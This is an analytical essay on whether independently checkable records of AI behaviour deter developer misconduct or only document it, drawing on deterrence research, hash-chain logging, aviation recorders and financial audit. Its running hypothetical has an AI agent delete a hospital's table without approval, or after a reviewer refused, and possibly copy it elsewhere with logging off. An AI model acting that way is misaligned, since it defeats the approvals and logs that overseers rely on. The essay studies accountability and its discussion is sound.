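# Whether checkable records of AI behaviour deter misconduct or only document it

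## What it means for a record to deter or to document

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep records of how those systems behave. These include tool logs, crash logs, test results, incident reports and transcripts. A transcript is the sequence of reasoning, actions and results that an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, produces during one run. Regulators, customers and researchers increasingly want to check these records themselves instead of accepting a company's summary. A record is independently checkable if someone who did not make it can verify it without relying on its maker's word.

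Checking could serve two purposes. Deterrence means that people refrain from an act because they expect that someone will find out and that they will suffer for it. Documentation means establishing afterwards what happened, in order to learn, repair, blame or compensate.

The same log can document misconduct or deter it. Suppose a company sells an agent that manages databases, and promises that the agent will delete nothing without an employee's approval. One night the agent deletes a hospital's appointment list, and the log records the deletion but no approval before it. The hospital can use the log to work out what it lost, engineers can use it to look for the fault, and a court can use it to decide who pays. Three months earlier, a manager had wanted to switch off the approval step because it slowed the product down. If she had expected an outside auditor to read the log, and the company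 to lose business over what the auditor found, she might have left the step on. The deletion would then not have happened, and the log would contain no sign that the threat of an audit had any effect.

People who propose AI reporting often expect it both to deter misconduct and to document it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that a duty to report safety evaluations could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety, because outside experts could then verify what companies claim. Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Towards an AI Accountability Policy*. They expect a public registry of AI systems to make developers compete on accountability, even if regulators use it only for transparency and bar nobody from the market. Both claims are predictions, and the engineers who design recorders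 tend to promise less. *RAI Black Box*, a design guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, says the recorder is for investigating why a system caused an accident or near miss. In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues adopt the usual analogy with aircraft flight recorders, but add that people still have to take testimony, gather physical evidence and interpret all the evidence together.

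### Accidents, broken promises and concealment

The missing approval in the hospital's log could have several explanations. The approval step may have had a bug that nobody knew about, which would make the deletion an accident. The manager may have switched the step off, or released the product after engineers told her that the step failed one time in fifty. Either would be misconduct, which is a developer's knowing or reckless breach of a duty or promise. Somebody may also have removed lines from the log after the deletion, or told the hospital that its own staff had approved it. Such concealment is also misconduct, even when it hides an accident.

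A threat can only deter someone who is making a choice. Nobody chose to introduce the bug, so a penalty for it could not have deterred anyone from doing so. A penalty can still influence earlier choices, such as how much testing to pay for, and a record may reduce accidents in that way. A record may also reduce accidents without any penalty, because engineers learn from it. Falco and colleagues point to good evidence that reporting and acting on near misses improves safety. A fall in accidents after a company installs a recorder is therefore only weak evidence of deterrence.

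Whether harm was accidental or reckless depends on what people knew and what care they owed, and written records establish much of that. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, which may be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 case, a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the duty of care, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. Under such a standard, an AI developer whose files contain a failed test and a decision to release anyway would have a weak defence. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation lowers the legal exposure of responsible developers. This is plausible, but documentation also gives an irresponsible developer a reason not to run the test, or not to write down the result.

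Concealing a breach is a later choice with different stakes. Before a release, a company weighs the savings from skipping a precaution, but after an accident it may weigh the entire cost of the accident against the risk of lying. A company can be honest in the first situation and dishonest in the second, so evidence that records deter cover-ups does not show that they deter the original breach.

### When an act costs more than it gains

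The economist Gary Becker set out the standard economic account of deterrence in 1968. In the essay, reprinted as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He writes that expected utility as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money terms, and U the value the person puts on money. For someone indifferent to risk the expression shrinks to Y − pf: the gain, minus the punishment weighted by its probability.

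Becker's single p hides several steps. As Nagin (2017), in *Deterrence*, points out, the certainty of punishment is a product of conditional probabilities, beginning with apprehension and ending with a sanction. For a record of AI behaviour the useful steps are detection, attribution (tying the act to the system and company responsible) and sanction. An act is deterred when

G < d × a × s × L

Here G is the gain over behaving properly, d is the chance of detection, a is the chance of attribution given detection, s is the chance of a sanction given both, and L is the size of the loss. The loss can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as censure or lost standing. Nagin notes that informal losses may far exceed formal ones. For a company, they would include departing customers and staff.

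Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose a developer has promised to run a six-week safety test before every release. Skipping it once is worth $10 million to the developer, and a sanction would cost it $200 million. Without a reliable log, outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of noticing the skipped test and, if they notice, a 50 per cent chance of proving who was responsible. A perfect log raises both chances to 100 per cent.

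| Log | Chance of a sanction after proof | Expected loss | Does skipping the test pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 1% | $0.2 million | Yes |
| Perfect | 1% | $2 million | Yes |
| Unreliable | 10% | $2 million | Yes |
| Perfect | 10% | $20 million | No |

In the second row, everyone can know exactly what the company did, and the company still comes out $8 million ahead. The log multiplies the expected loss by ten but doesn't change the company's decision. Better enforcement alone, in the third row, is no more effective. The log does lower the amount of enforcement needed for deterrence. A sanction must follow proof more than 5 per cent of the time with the perfect log, compared with more than 50 per cent without it. If the chance of a sanction stays at 1 per cent, even the perfect log won't deter the company unless the loss exceeds $1 billion.

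The formula simplifies how real companies work. A manager may collect a bonus for an early release and leave before the loss arrives, in which case the formula should use her gains and losses instead of the firm's. The probabilities are also managers' beliefs, so a log they have never heard of, or think nobody reads, adds nothing to d, however good it is.

### Certainty and severity

Doubling the probability of punishment deters a person who is indifferent to risk as much as doubling its size does. Becker knew that people with judicial experience thought probability mattered more, and he showed that in his model this holds only if offenders like risk. He also drew the awkward conclusion that, because catching people costs money, the cheapest policy against offenders who are indifferent to risk is to catch almost none of them and give those few enormous punishments.

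The evidence since then gives that policy little support. Nagin concludes from his reviews that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of punishment. Among the studies he finds convincing, one by David Lee and Justin McCrary found almost no drop in offending at 18, when young people in Florida pass to the much harsher adult courts. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect either. California's "three strikes" law lowered arrest rates by about 20 per cent among people who faced a third strike, though the cost of the imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. Visible policing did better. In a randomised trial in high-crime places, doubling patrols cut calls to the police about crime by 6 to 13 per cent.

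Logs raise the chance of being caught, but Nagin's qualifications weaken the case for simply keeping more of them. He stresses that certainty has to end in a "distasteful consequence", even if a modest one. In an experiment with unpaid court fines, people paid when a short spell in jail was both imminent and likely. He also distinguishes police who act as sentinels, whose presence prevents crime, from police who catch offenders afterwards, and he credits most of the deterrence to the sentinels. Better investigation after the event probably adds little to the risk of capture. A log that an outsider reads every week is closer to the sentinel's role than one that somebody opens only after a disaster.

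Evidence about street crime is a doubtful guide to companies. Nagin recounts that when German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud rose much less. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) offers more direct evidence, combining 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. Among measures that regulators used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and it did not do so consistently. Combinations of measures deterred both companies and individuals far more reliably. The paper favours consistent inspections along with some cooperation with the industry or education for it, which fits the finding on certainty. It does not favour a rule that only requires companies to keep records.

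The effect of swift punishment is less settled. A review by NSI (2024) ranks speed second, behind likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin is more guarded, because researchers have studied speed much less and theory gives no clear prediction for punishments other than fines.

### What makes a record checkable

The values of d and a depend on the kind of record a company keeps. People usually think first of integrity, which means that the entries haven't changed since someone wrote them. A tamper-evident record is built so that a reader can detect later changes. Completeness means that nothing relevant was left out, and it is much harder to secure. A log with perfect integrity can still be incomplete if it records only a system's harmless actions.

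Attribution requires the record to identify the system and the company responsible. This takes some care with AI because one model may run inside many firms' products, and its developer may replace it with a new version overnight. An entry that lists only a customer's account does not show who built the system.

Custody concerns who holds the record, who can delete it and how long they must keep it. Finally, a record needs a reader with access, competence, time and a reason to look. Publication does not guarantee one. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a field experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In some villages, Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for their spending. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but on average the amount of missing money did not fall measurably. The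 invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal interest in checking, but not missing sand and gravel, which made up most of the spending and whose loss fell on no particular villager.

### What a hash chain proves

The common way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and finding two texts with the same fingerprint is infeasible. In a chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry together with the fingerprint before it. Here is the hospital's log as a chain, with invented three-digit fingerprints (real ones are far longer):

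| Entry | Text | What goes into the hash | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10 Agent asks to delete table | Entry 1 | 418 |
| 2 | 02:11 Reviewer refuses | 418 and entry 2 | 962 |
| 3 | 02:12 Agent deletes table | 962 and entry 3 | 075 |

Suppose the company sends the last fingerprint, 075, to an outside auditor that night. A week later, someone at the company changes entry 2 to "Reviewer approves". The second fingerprint becomes, say, 530, which goes into the third hash and changes the last fingerprint to 287. When the auditor asks for the log and recomputes the chain, she gets 287 instead of 075, so she knows that someone has altered the log even if she had never seen any of the entries before.

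The match proves that the company committed to these entries, in this order, when it sent 075. It doesn't prove that the entries are true or complete. If the reviewer never saw the request and the software wrote "refuses" by default, the chain preserves that error. The three entries would also still verify if the agent had copied the table to another server at 02:13 with logging switched off.

The fingerprint is also useless unless someone outside the company holds it. If the company alone has 075, it can recompute the chain around the false entry and present 287 as the original. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) starts from the premise that nobody detects tampering without examining the log, and that a log-keeper who knows a particular entry will escape audit can alter it safely. The paper also describes how a log-keeper can show different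 logs to different auditors. The company could show one auditor a chain in which the reviewer refuses and another a chain in which the reviewer approves. Each chain is internally consistent, so the auditors discover the fraud only if they compare fingerprints.

It matters whom a log is designed to guard against. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) addresses the case of a machine that an intruder might capture. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over at noon therefore cannot forge the morning's entries, but he can write whatever he likes from then on. The scheme relies on a second, trusted machine that knows the starting key, so it does not protect against an AI developer who owns both machines. Crosby and Wallach instead assume that the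 log's keeper is untrustworthy from the beginning, which is closer to the position of a company that records its own conduct.

No such method stops anyone from destroying a log. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing that takes hardware that nobody can overwrite, or a paper printout. If the company wipes the hospital's log, the auditor's 075 shows that a log once existed, but she cannot rebuild any entry from it. Whether the company is penalised for the wiping depends on whether a court or regulator treats a missing log as a breach in itself, which is again a question of s.

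Making records easy to check also helps, because people can then check them often. Verifying one event in a plain chain of 80 million could take an 800-megabyte file. Crosby and Wallach cut this to 3 kilobytes by arranging the hashes in a branching structure called a Merkle tree.

### Telling deterrence from repair

When a newspaper prints a company's logs and the company then fixes its product, the record has led to a repair. The manager may also have learned to fear the next disclosure, but the fix alone doesn't show that. Evidence of deterrence would show that people changed their conduct after learning that a check was coming, and before any incident or exposure.

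The audit part of Olken's experiment comes close to an ideal test of deterrence. After the villages had received their money but before they began to build, he told randomly chosen villages that government auditors would examine their projects. This raised the chance of an audit from about 4 per cent to nearly 100. Missing spending was about eight percentage points lower than in the other villages. Prosecution was rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at open village meetings, so officials could expect some disgrace. Even so, almost 20 per cent of the money remained unaccounted for in the audited villages. Olken suggests this was because most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and would not have proved a crime.

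How he measured theft matters as much as the random choice. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, priced the materials with local suppliers and asked villagers what wages they had received, then compared the total with the officials' accounts. If he had counted only the irregularities in those accounts, a fall could have meant less theft or just better bookkeeping. AI logs pose the same problem, since fewer recorded breaches may mean fewer breaches or less recording. Nagin similarly argues that arrests per reported crime cannot measure how much crime the police deter, because deterred crimes never happen. He also warns that simple comparisons can mislead because crime and punishment influence each other. The AI companies with the worst incidents may face the strictest record-keeping, and a simple comparison would then make records look harmful.

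Without an experiment, the order of events and the breadth of the change are the best guides to whether a record deterred misconduct. If one company's exposure leads a rival to restore a safety test before anyone has looked at the rival's logs, the record has deterred the rival. If the exposed company corrects only the fault that was publicised, that is repair rather than deterrence. If it also ends breaches that no outsider had found, deterrence becomes the more likely explanation, unless the misconduct has moved somewhere the record does not cover. Some of it apparently moved in the Indonesian villages, where officials who knew that auditors were coming gave more of the road-building jobs to their own relatives.

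## Flight recorders and confidential safety reports in aviation

Falco and colleagues, who want AI to have accident investigators as well as recorders, credit flight recorders with a "pivotal role" in making aviation safe. In addition, crews write confidential reports about their own mistakes, airlines analyse data from ordinary flights, and factories document the work on each aircraft. American law deliberately restricts punishment based on the recordings, the reports and the flight data. If these three kinds of record have made flying safer, fear of punishment may explain little of the improvement.

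### What the recorders store

An airliner carries two recorders in cases built to survive a crash. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, heading, engine settings and the positions of the controls. American rules require at least 88 kinds of measurement on airliners built after August 2002. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and the sounds around them. Investigators can use these sounds to work out engine speed or when the landing gear came down. Both devices record in a loop, overwriting the oldest material.

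The Australian scientist David Warren proposed a combined voice and data recorder in a 1954 memo, *A Device for Assisting Investigation into Aircraft Accidents*. Investigators were then trying to explain the crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. The United States required data recorders on large, high-flying airliners from 1958. Voice recorders followed in 1966, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Early voice recorders kept 30 minutes of sound, and later ones kept two hours. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises this to 25 hours for newly built aircraft, a standard that Europe has applied to large new aircraft since 2021.

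After an accident, the recorders usually go to a laboratory at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that investigates accidents and has no power to fine anyone. If the NTSB does not take part, the FAA may set up its own team and read the voice recorder. When the investigation ends, the recorders go back to their owner.

### Limits on using recordings to punish

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the international rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. States should also restrict cockpit recordings to investigations unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of another use outweighs the harm to future investigations.

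American law has its own limits on the use of cockpit recordings and accident reports. Section 1114 of Title 49 of the US Code forbids the NTSB to release a cockpit recording to the public, although the agency must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. Under section 1154, people suing over a crash can normally obtain the recording only if a judge listens to it privately and decides they cannot have a fair trial without it. The same section bars the NTSB's accident report from being used as evidence in suits for damages. FAA regulations prohibit the agency from using a cockpit voice recording to fine a pilot or to suspend or revoke a licence.

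These rules leave pilots exposed in other ways. The FAA acknowledges that it cannot control what an airline does with a recording once the device is returned. When the agency proposed 25-hour recorders, 37 of the 114 submissions raised privacy concerns. The Independent Pilots Association, a union, wrote that some countries use recordings to prosecute crews despite Annex 13. The Teamsters union warned that pilots would speak less openly if employers could misinterpret a whole day of conversation. These commenters had an interest in the outcome, but their fears show that a recorder can influence people even where the regulator has promised not to use it. That influence may also be harmful, since a junior pilot who censors himself may fail to question a captain's mistake.

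### How a confidential report works

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. As NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, there was no system for passing United's warning to other airlines.

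The FAA wanted to hear about such near misses but recognised that crews would not trust an agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association. The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles a report. A pilot, controller, dispatcher, mechanic, flight attendant or drone operator fills in a form, with identifying details on a strip at the top. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, removes all other identifying information and destroys the original.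 Reports that analysts have studied in detail go into a public database in anonymous form.

The strip is valuable because the FAA will waive the penalty for some violations if the person responsible reported them. It may still find that a violation took place, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person lacks the competence to hold a licence.
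- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

A separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, bars the FAA from using the report itself, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, except where it concerns an accident or a criminal offence.

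A pilot who sets the wrong altitude, descends 400 feet too low and files a report that evening pays no fine and keeps flying, even if radar data lead the FAA to find a violation. She would lose this waiver of penalties if she had descended on purpose to save time. The FAA still could not use her report against her and would have to prove the breach from radar or other evidence. Neither protection would apply if she had hit another aircraft. The waiver therefore excludes knowing breaches, the clearest cases of misconduct.

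The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023. Air traffic also grew and online forms made filing easier, so the increase does not measure trust. AOPA's legal guide for pilots, *NASA ASRS Reports*, notes that reporters often file to obtain the waiver. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify what they write, and once the agency has destroyed the originals, nobody else can verify much either. The system gives up independent checking to get information that it might otherwise never receive.

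Confidential safety reports do lead to fixes. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that crews could miss in bad weather. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts since 1976, but it calls the number of accidents they prevented "unknowable" and does not estimate it.

### Finding a risky approach before a crash

Confidential reports depend on people noticing their own mistakes and deciding to write them down, but routine flight-data monitoring does not. Many airliners carry a quick access recorder, which stores much the same measurements as the crash-protected data recorder but is easier to download from. The airline collects the data after ordinary flights, and software checks each flight against set limits. American programmes of this kind are called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA).

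Landing approaches illustrate this. Airlines typically require an aircraft to be ready for landing by 1,000 feet above the runway, close to its target speed and descending no faster than 1,000 feet a minute. Otherwise, the crew should "go around", which means abandoning the approach and trying again. Suppose the software flags 9 per cent of approaches to one airport as too fast at that point, compared with 3 per cent elsewhere. Every aircraft landed safely, and each crew may have thought its approach was unusual. When analysts compare the flight paths, they find that controllers keep aircraft too high until late in the approach. The airline can then ask for a different procedure and warn its crews.

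Airlines and pilots were slow to accept Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programmes. AVweb's magazine article *FOQA* describes fears that the data would reach FAA enforcement staff, journalists using freedom-of-information law, and lawyers in civil suits. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) addressed the first fear with a rule protecting airlines and their employees from enforcement based on FOQA data, unless the act was criminal or deliberate. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* circular explains that an airline may run a programme without permission but needs FAA approval to receive this protection. An FAA order, *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), addresses the second fear by protecting data that airlines give the agency from public disclosure. Inside the airline,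 a "gatekeeper", often a representative of the pilots' union, is usually the only person who can link a flight to its crew.

There is much less evidence on whether monitoring changes pilots' conduct. In the 1990s the FAA estimated that a programme covering 50 aircraft would cost about $760,000 a year and save $1.65 million in fuel, maintenance and accident costs, but this was a forecast. *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2020), the best-designed study of pilots' conduct under monitoring, describes an eight-month experiment with 335 Virgin Atlantic captains. The airline told all of them that it would measure three fuel-saving habits, such as taxiing with an engine switched off after landing. It then randomly chose some captains to receive feedback, some to receive personal targets as well, and some to receive targets linked to charitable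 donations. Targets improved the captains' performance. Captains who received only the initial announcement also improved on their earlier conduct.

The comparison between groups is strong evidence because targets were assigned at random. The effect of the announcement is less certain, because it comes from comparing captains with their own past behaviour, and other things may have changed. It is still suggestive, since the aircraft had recorded the relevant data before the experiment, but captains apparently changed their habits when they learned that somebody would look at those particular habits. The airline did not threaten to punish anyone, so the result shows the effect of attention rather than penalties.

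The evidence on safety is less encouraging. The Flight Safety Foundation's go-around project (2017) found that crews continued to a landing after about 97 per cent of unstable approaches, although airline policies required them to go around. They were flying recorded aircraft, often at airlines that analysed the recordings. Most probably judged that they could land safely, and nearly all of them did, but such frequent violations are poor evidence that recording deters misconduct.

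Nobody has run a comparable experiment on accident rates, and accidents are too rare for a single airline to learn much from its own. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF, 2026) reviewed its members' voluntary reports and concluded that the reports show where risk is concentrated but not yet how much it has changed.

### The missing record of a Boeing door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,800 feet, six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where an emergency exit can be fitted. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the accident to four bolts that were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

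The data recorder preserved the whole flight. Its data, along with data from the quick access recorder and the pressure controllers' memory, helped investigators rule out a fault in the cabin pressure system, whose warning light had come on during earlier flights. The cockpit audio from the flight was lost because the voice recorder's two-hour loop kept running on the ground. Alaska's manual included an instruction to pull the recorder's circuit breaker after an accident, but the crew did not do so. By the time mechanics switched the recorder off, the oldest surviving sound came from about 80 minutes after the panel blew out. Investigators therefore could not fully explain why the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to hear each other. Overwritten recordings have hampered more than 20 NTSB investigations since October 2018.

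A more important record was missing from Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. In September 2023, staff found five faulty rivets next to the plug. A contract mechanic working for Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier responsible for the repair, stamped the job as complete. Boeing's inspectors discovered that the stamp was false only when they looked at the rivets and found that somebody had just painted over them. Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused two aircraft.

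Replacing the rivets meant removing the plug's bolts and opening it. Boeing's procedures required a "removal record" for such work, and a note in the factory's tracking system on 17 September reminded staff to write one first, but nobody did. The plug was open by the next morning. Someone closed it without the bolts on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the team authorised to close it was on duty. A photograph that employees sent each other that evening shows the closed plug with no bolts in the three visible bolt positions. On 20 September an inspector, whose task did not involve looking at the aircraft, signed off the repair after checking that the other steps had signatures.

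If the removal record had existed, it would have listed the bolts to refit and required an inspection of the closed plug. It could have prevented the accident by reminding workers what to do, without deterring anyone. Its absence also made it hard to establish who had done the work. The NTSB reconstructed events from badge logs, text messages and interviews, but no witness said they knew who had opened or closed the plug. Boeing kept its factory video for only 30 days. In June 2024 a Boeing executive told journalists that the crew who move aircraft had closed the plug, but at a hearing in August she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had. The NTSB, which had not authorised the briefing, stopped sharing new investigative information with the company.

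Older records already showed problems with the removal procedure. The instruction was more than 50 pages long, and Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. It featured in 16 regulatory compliance cases from 2018 to 2023, nine of which Boeing had disclosed voluntarily. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrective actions each time, but the failures continued. In the year before October 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged breaches at Renton but did not cite the instruction in any of them. The agency typically kept enforcement records for only five years, which made a ten-year pattern harder to see.

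It is debatable whether any of this was misconduct. The NTSB attributes the missing bolts to human error and blames Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight. A worker who doesn't know that a task needs a form has made a mistake, but a company that knows for years that its staff skip the form, and whose remedies keep failing, comes closer to recklessness. The NTSB does not accuse Boeing of that.

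After the accident, the FAA put more inspectors in the factories, stopped Boeing from expanding production of the 737 MAX and met its managers weekly to review progress. In September 2025 it proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations, some of them connected with the door plug. The limit on production probably cost Boeing far more. Boeing revised the removal instruction, allowed only specially trained employees to start a removal record, and required new members of the door team to perform each task ten times under supervision. It also developed a device to stop workers from fitting the wall panels until they have secured the plug, even if somebody forgets the paperwork again. In May 2025 it expected to install the device on new aircraft in 2026.

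Alaska Airlines added the voice recorder's circuit breaker to its emergency checklists. In May 2024 Congress required 25-hour recorders on new airliners from May 2025 and gave airlines until May 2030 to fit them to existing ones. The FAA's 2026 rule extends the requirement to large business jets from February 2027 and smaller aircraft two years later, but only to newly built ones. All these changes fix problems that the accident or the investigation had already exposed.

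### Did recorders discourage bad conduct?

Falco and colleagues credit flight recorders with making aviation safe by helping people understand accidents. That claim is easy to defend, because an explanation of one crash can lead to a new part, warning or procedure across a whole fleet. There is much less support for the stronger claim that recorders made flying safe by discouraging bad conduct.

Pilots already want to avoid crashing, so being recorded gives them little extra reason to. Recording could do more to deter smaller breaches that usually end safely, such as continuing an unstable approach, but cockpit voice recorders kept only the last two hours, which were normally overwritten before anyone listened. Routine data monitoring does capture these breaches, but the law protects crews from most FAA penalties based on that data. Airlines have also adopted better engines, radar, simulators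 and collision warnings since the 1950s, so the long fall in accidents can't be used to measure how much recorders contributed, or how much of that contribution came from deterrence.

Manufacturers and airlines survive crashes that kill pilots, so they have more reason to fear what a recorder might reveal. Yet the 737 MAX carried both a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the aircraft's flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The flight data recorders helped show how it had pushed the aircraft's noses down, but they could not record what Boeing employees had told the FAA years earlier.

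Flight recordings probably deter some misconduct. Airlines can discipline pilots using recordings in their possession, the protections for FOQA data do not cover deliberate acts, and the unions' comments show that pilots take the risk seriously. But nobody has measured how much misconduct this prevents, and the evidence on go-arounds suggests that a lot still occurs.

### Candour and punishment

Defenders of the protections reply that a stronger threat of punishment would make flying more dangerous because people would stop reporting their mistakes. ACSF, for instance, argues that crews describe their own errors more fully when a report cannot lead to enforcement. Its review does not prove this, because it has no comparison group of crews without protection, but the argument is still sound for honest mistakes. Suppose 1,000 pilots a month accidentally stray from their assigned altitude, and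 radar catches 50 of them. Suspending those 50 would deter few such errors. If a waiver persuades 500 of the 1,000 to report, analysts may discover that 200 misread the same chart, and correcting it could prevent hundreds of errors.

The objection is that carelessness is partly a choice. A pilot who rushes his checklists can report each resulting violation as inadvertent and avoid suspension. The waiver's conditions limit this, since the FAA can still record the violation, and another within five years brings the normal penalty. But recording a violation deters less than also penalising it, and the FAA has to judge whether it was inadvertent from evidence obtained without the report. The waiver never covers accidents, but it can cover near misses. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes a similar division for AI, with compulsory reports of severe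 harm and voluntary reports of lesser problems.

Candour also depends partly on the threat of punishment. A pilot who files a report to obtain the waiver is trying to avoid a possible FAA suspension. If the agency abolished suspensions, she would lose that reason to file, although she might still want to warn others. The threat gives her a reason to seek the waiver only if the FAA can discover some violations without her help.

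The argument for protection is weaker for a company than for a pilot. A mechanic who admits a mistake may risk his livelihood, and he can seldom redesign the procedure that caused it. A manufacturer can redesign the procedure, and it gains from delay if the remedy is expensive. Boeing had itself disclosed nine breaches linked to its removal procedure, and employees had complained about the procedure through an internal reporting system. The FAA and Boeing's managers therefore had much of the information that confidential reporting is meant to produce, but they still had not corrected the procedure when someone closed the plug without its bolts.

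## Financial audit and the question of who pays the auditor

The Boeing inspector who signed off the rivet repair checked other people's signatures without looking at the aircraft. A financial auditor has to go further and compare a company's books with other evidence. American law has required listed companies to hire outside auditors since the 1930s, and Falco and colleagues want independent AI audits to follow the same model. A problem with this model is that the company being audited normally chooses and pays the auditor.

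### What an audit checks

An external auditor is an accounting firm that examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Suppose a manufacturer reports that customers owe it $400 million on 9,000 invoices. The firm has no time to check them all, so it selects a sample, writes directly to the customers named on those invoices, and looks for delivery notes and later payments. If some of those customers have never heard of the manufacturer, the firm has found invented sales.

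An auditor cannot find omissions by sampling invoices that are in the books. To look for unrecorded debts, she starts outside the books, with payments that left the company's bank account after the end of the year, and checks whether the accounts already showed the bills those payments settled.

An auditor of AI logs would need to work in both directions too. She could test accuracy by picking an entry from the log and asking the customer whether the agent did what the entry describes. To test completeness, she would have to start with something the customer had noticed, such as a missing table, and look for it in the log. That requires information from someone other than the developer.

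Auditors offer "reasonable assurance" that financial statements contain no material misstatement, meaning none large enough to matter to a sensible investor. This is less than many people assume. Auditors can miss a fraud in which managers and customers forge matching documents. They also do not vouch for the company's general conduct, and an AI incident may not appear in its securities filings.

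### Enron and the shredded papers

Executives at Enron, an energy company in Houston, hid debts and losses in partnerships that its finance chief helped run. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for consulting and other work, so it could have lost both sources of income by quarrelling with Enron.

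In October 2001, Andersen managers reminded staff to follow the firm's document policy, which called for destroying many documents. An inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, was becoming likely. According to the Supreme Court's ruling in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), staff kept shredding documents after Enron had told Andersen about the SEC's first letter. The SEC served a subpoena on 8 November, and the next day an assistant to the partner in charge of the Enron audit told colleagues to stop. Staff stopped only when a vague legal risk became clear, as deterrence theory predicts.

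A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and a judge later fined the firm $500,000. By then most of its clients had left, and it gave up auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong, but the firm had already lost almost all its business. That loss was far larger than the fine, yet the prospect of it had not kept Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

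### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after a second huge accounting fraud came to light at the telephone company WorldCom. The Act requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to sign each annual and quarterly report, certifying that they have reviewed it and know of no material falsehood in it. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the act was wilful. The signature helps with attribution, since an executive can no longer plead that he never read the accounts, but it does not guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the provision, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 although several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

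The Act also allows up to twenty years in prison for anyone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. This closed much of the legal gap that existed when Andersen's staff destroyed Enron records. The offence covers more than financial records, so prosecutors could also charge an AI developer who wiped logs to obstruct such an investigation.

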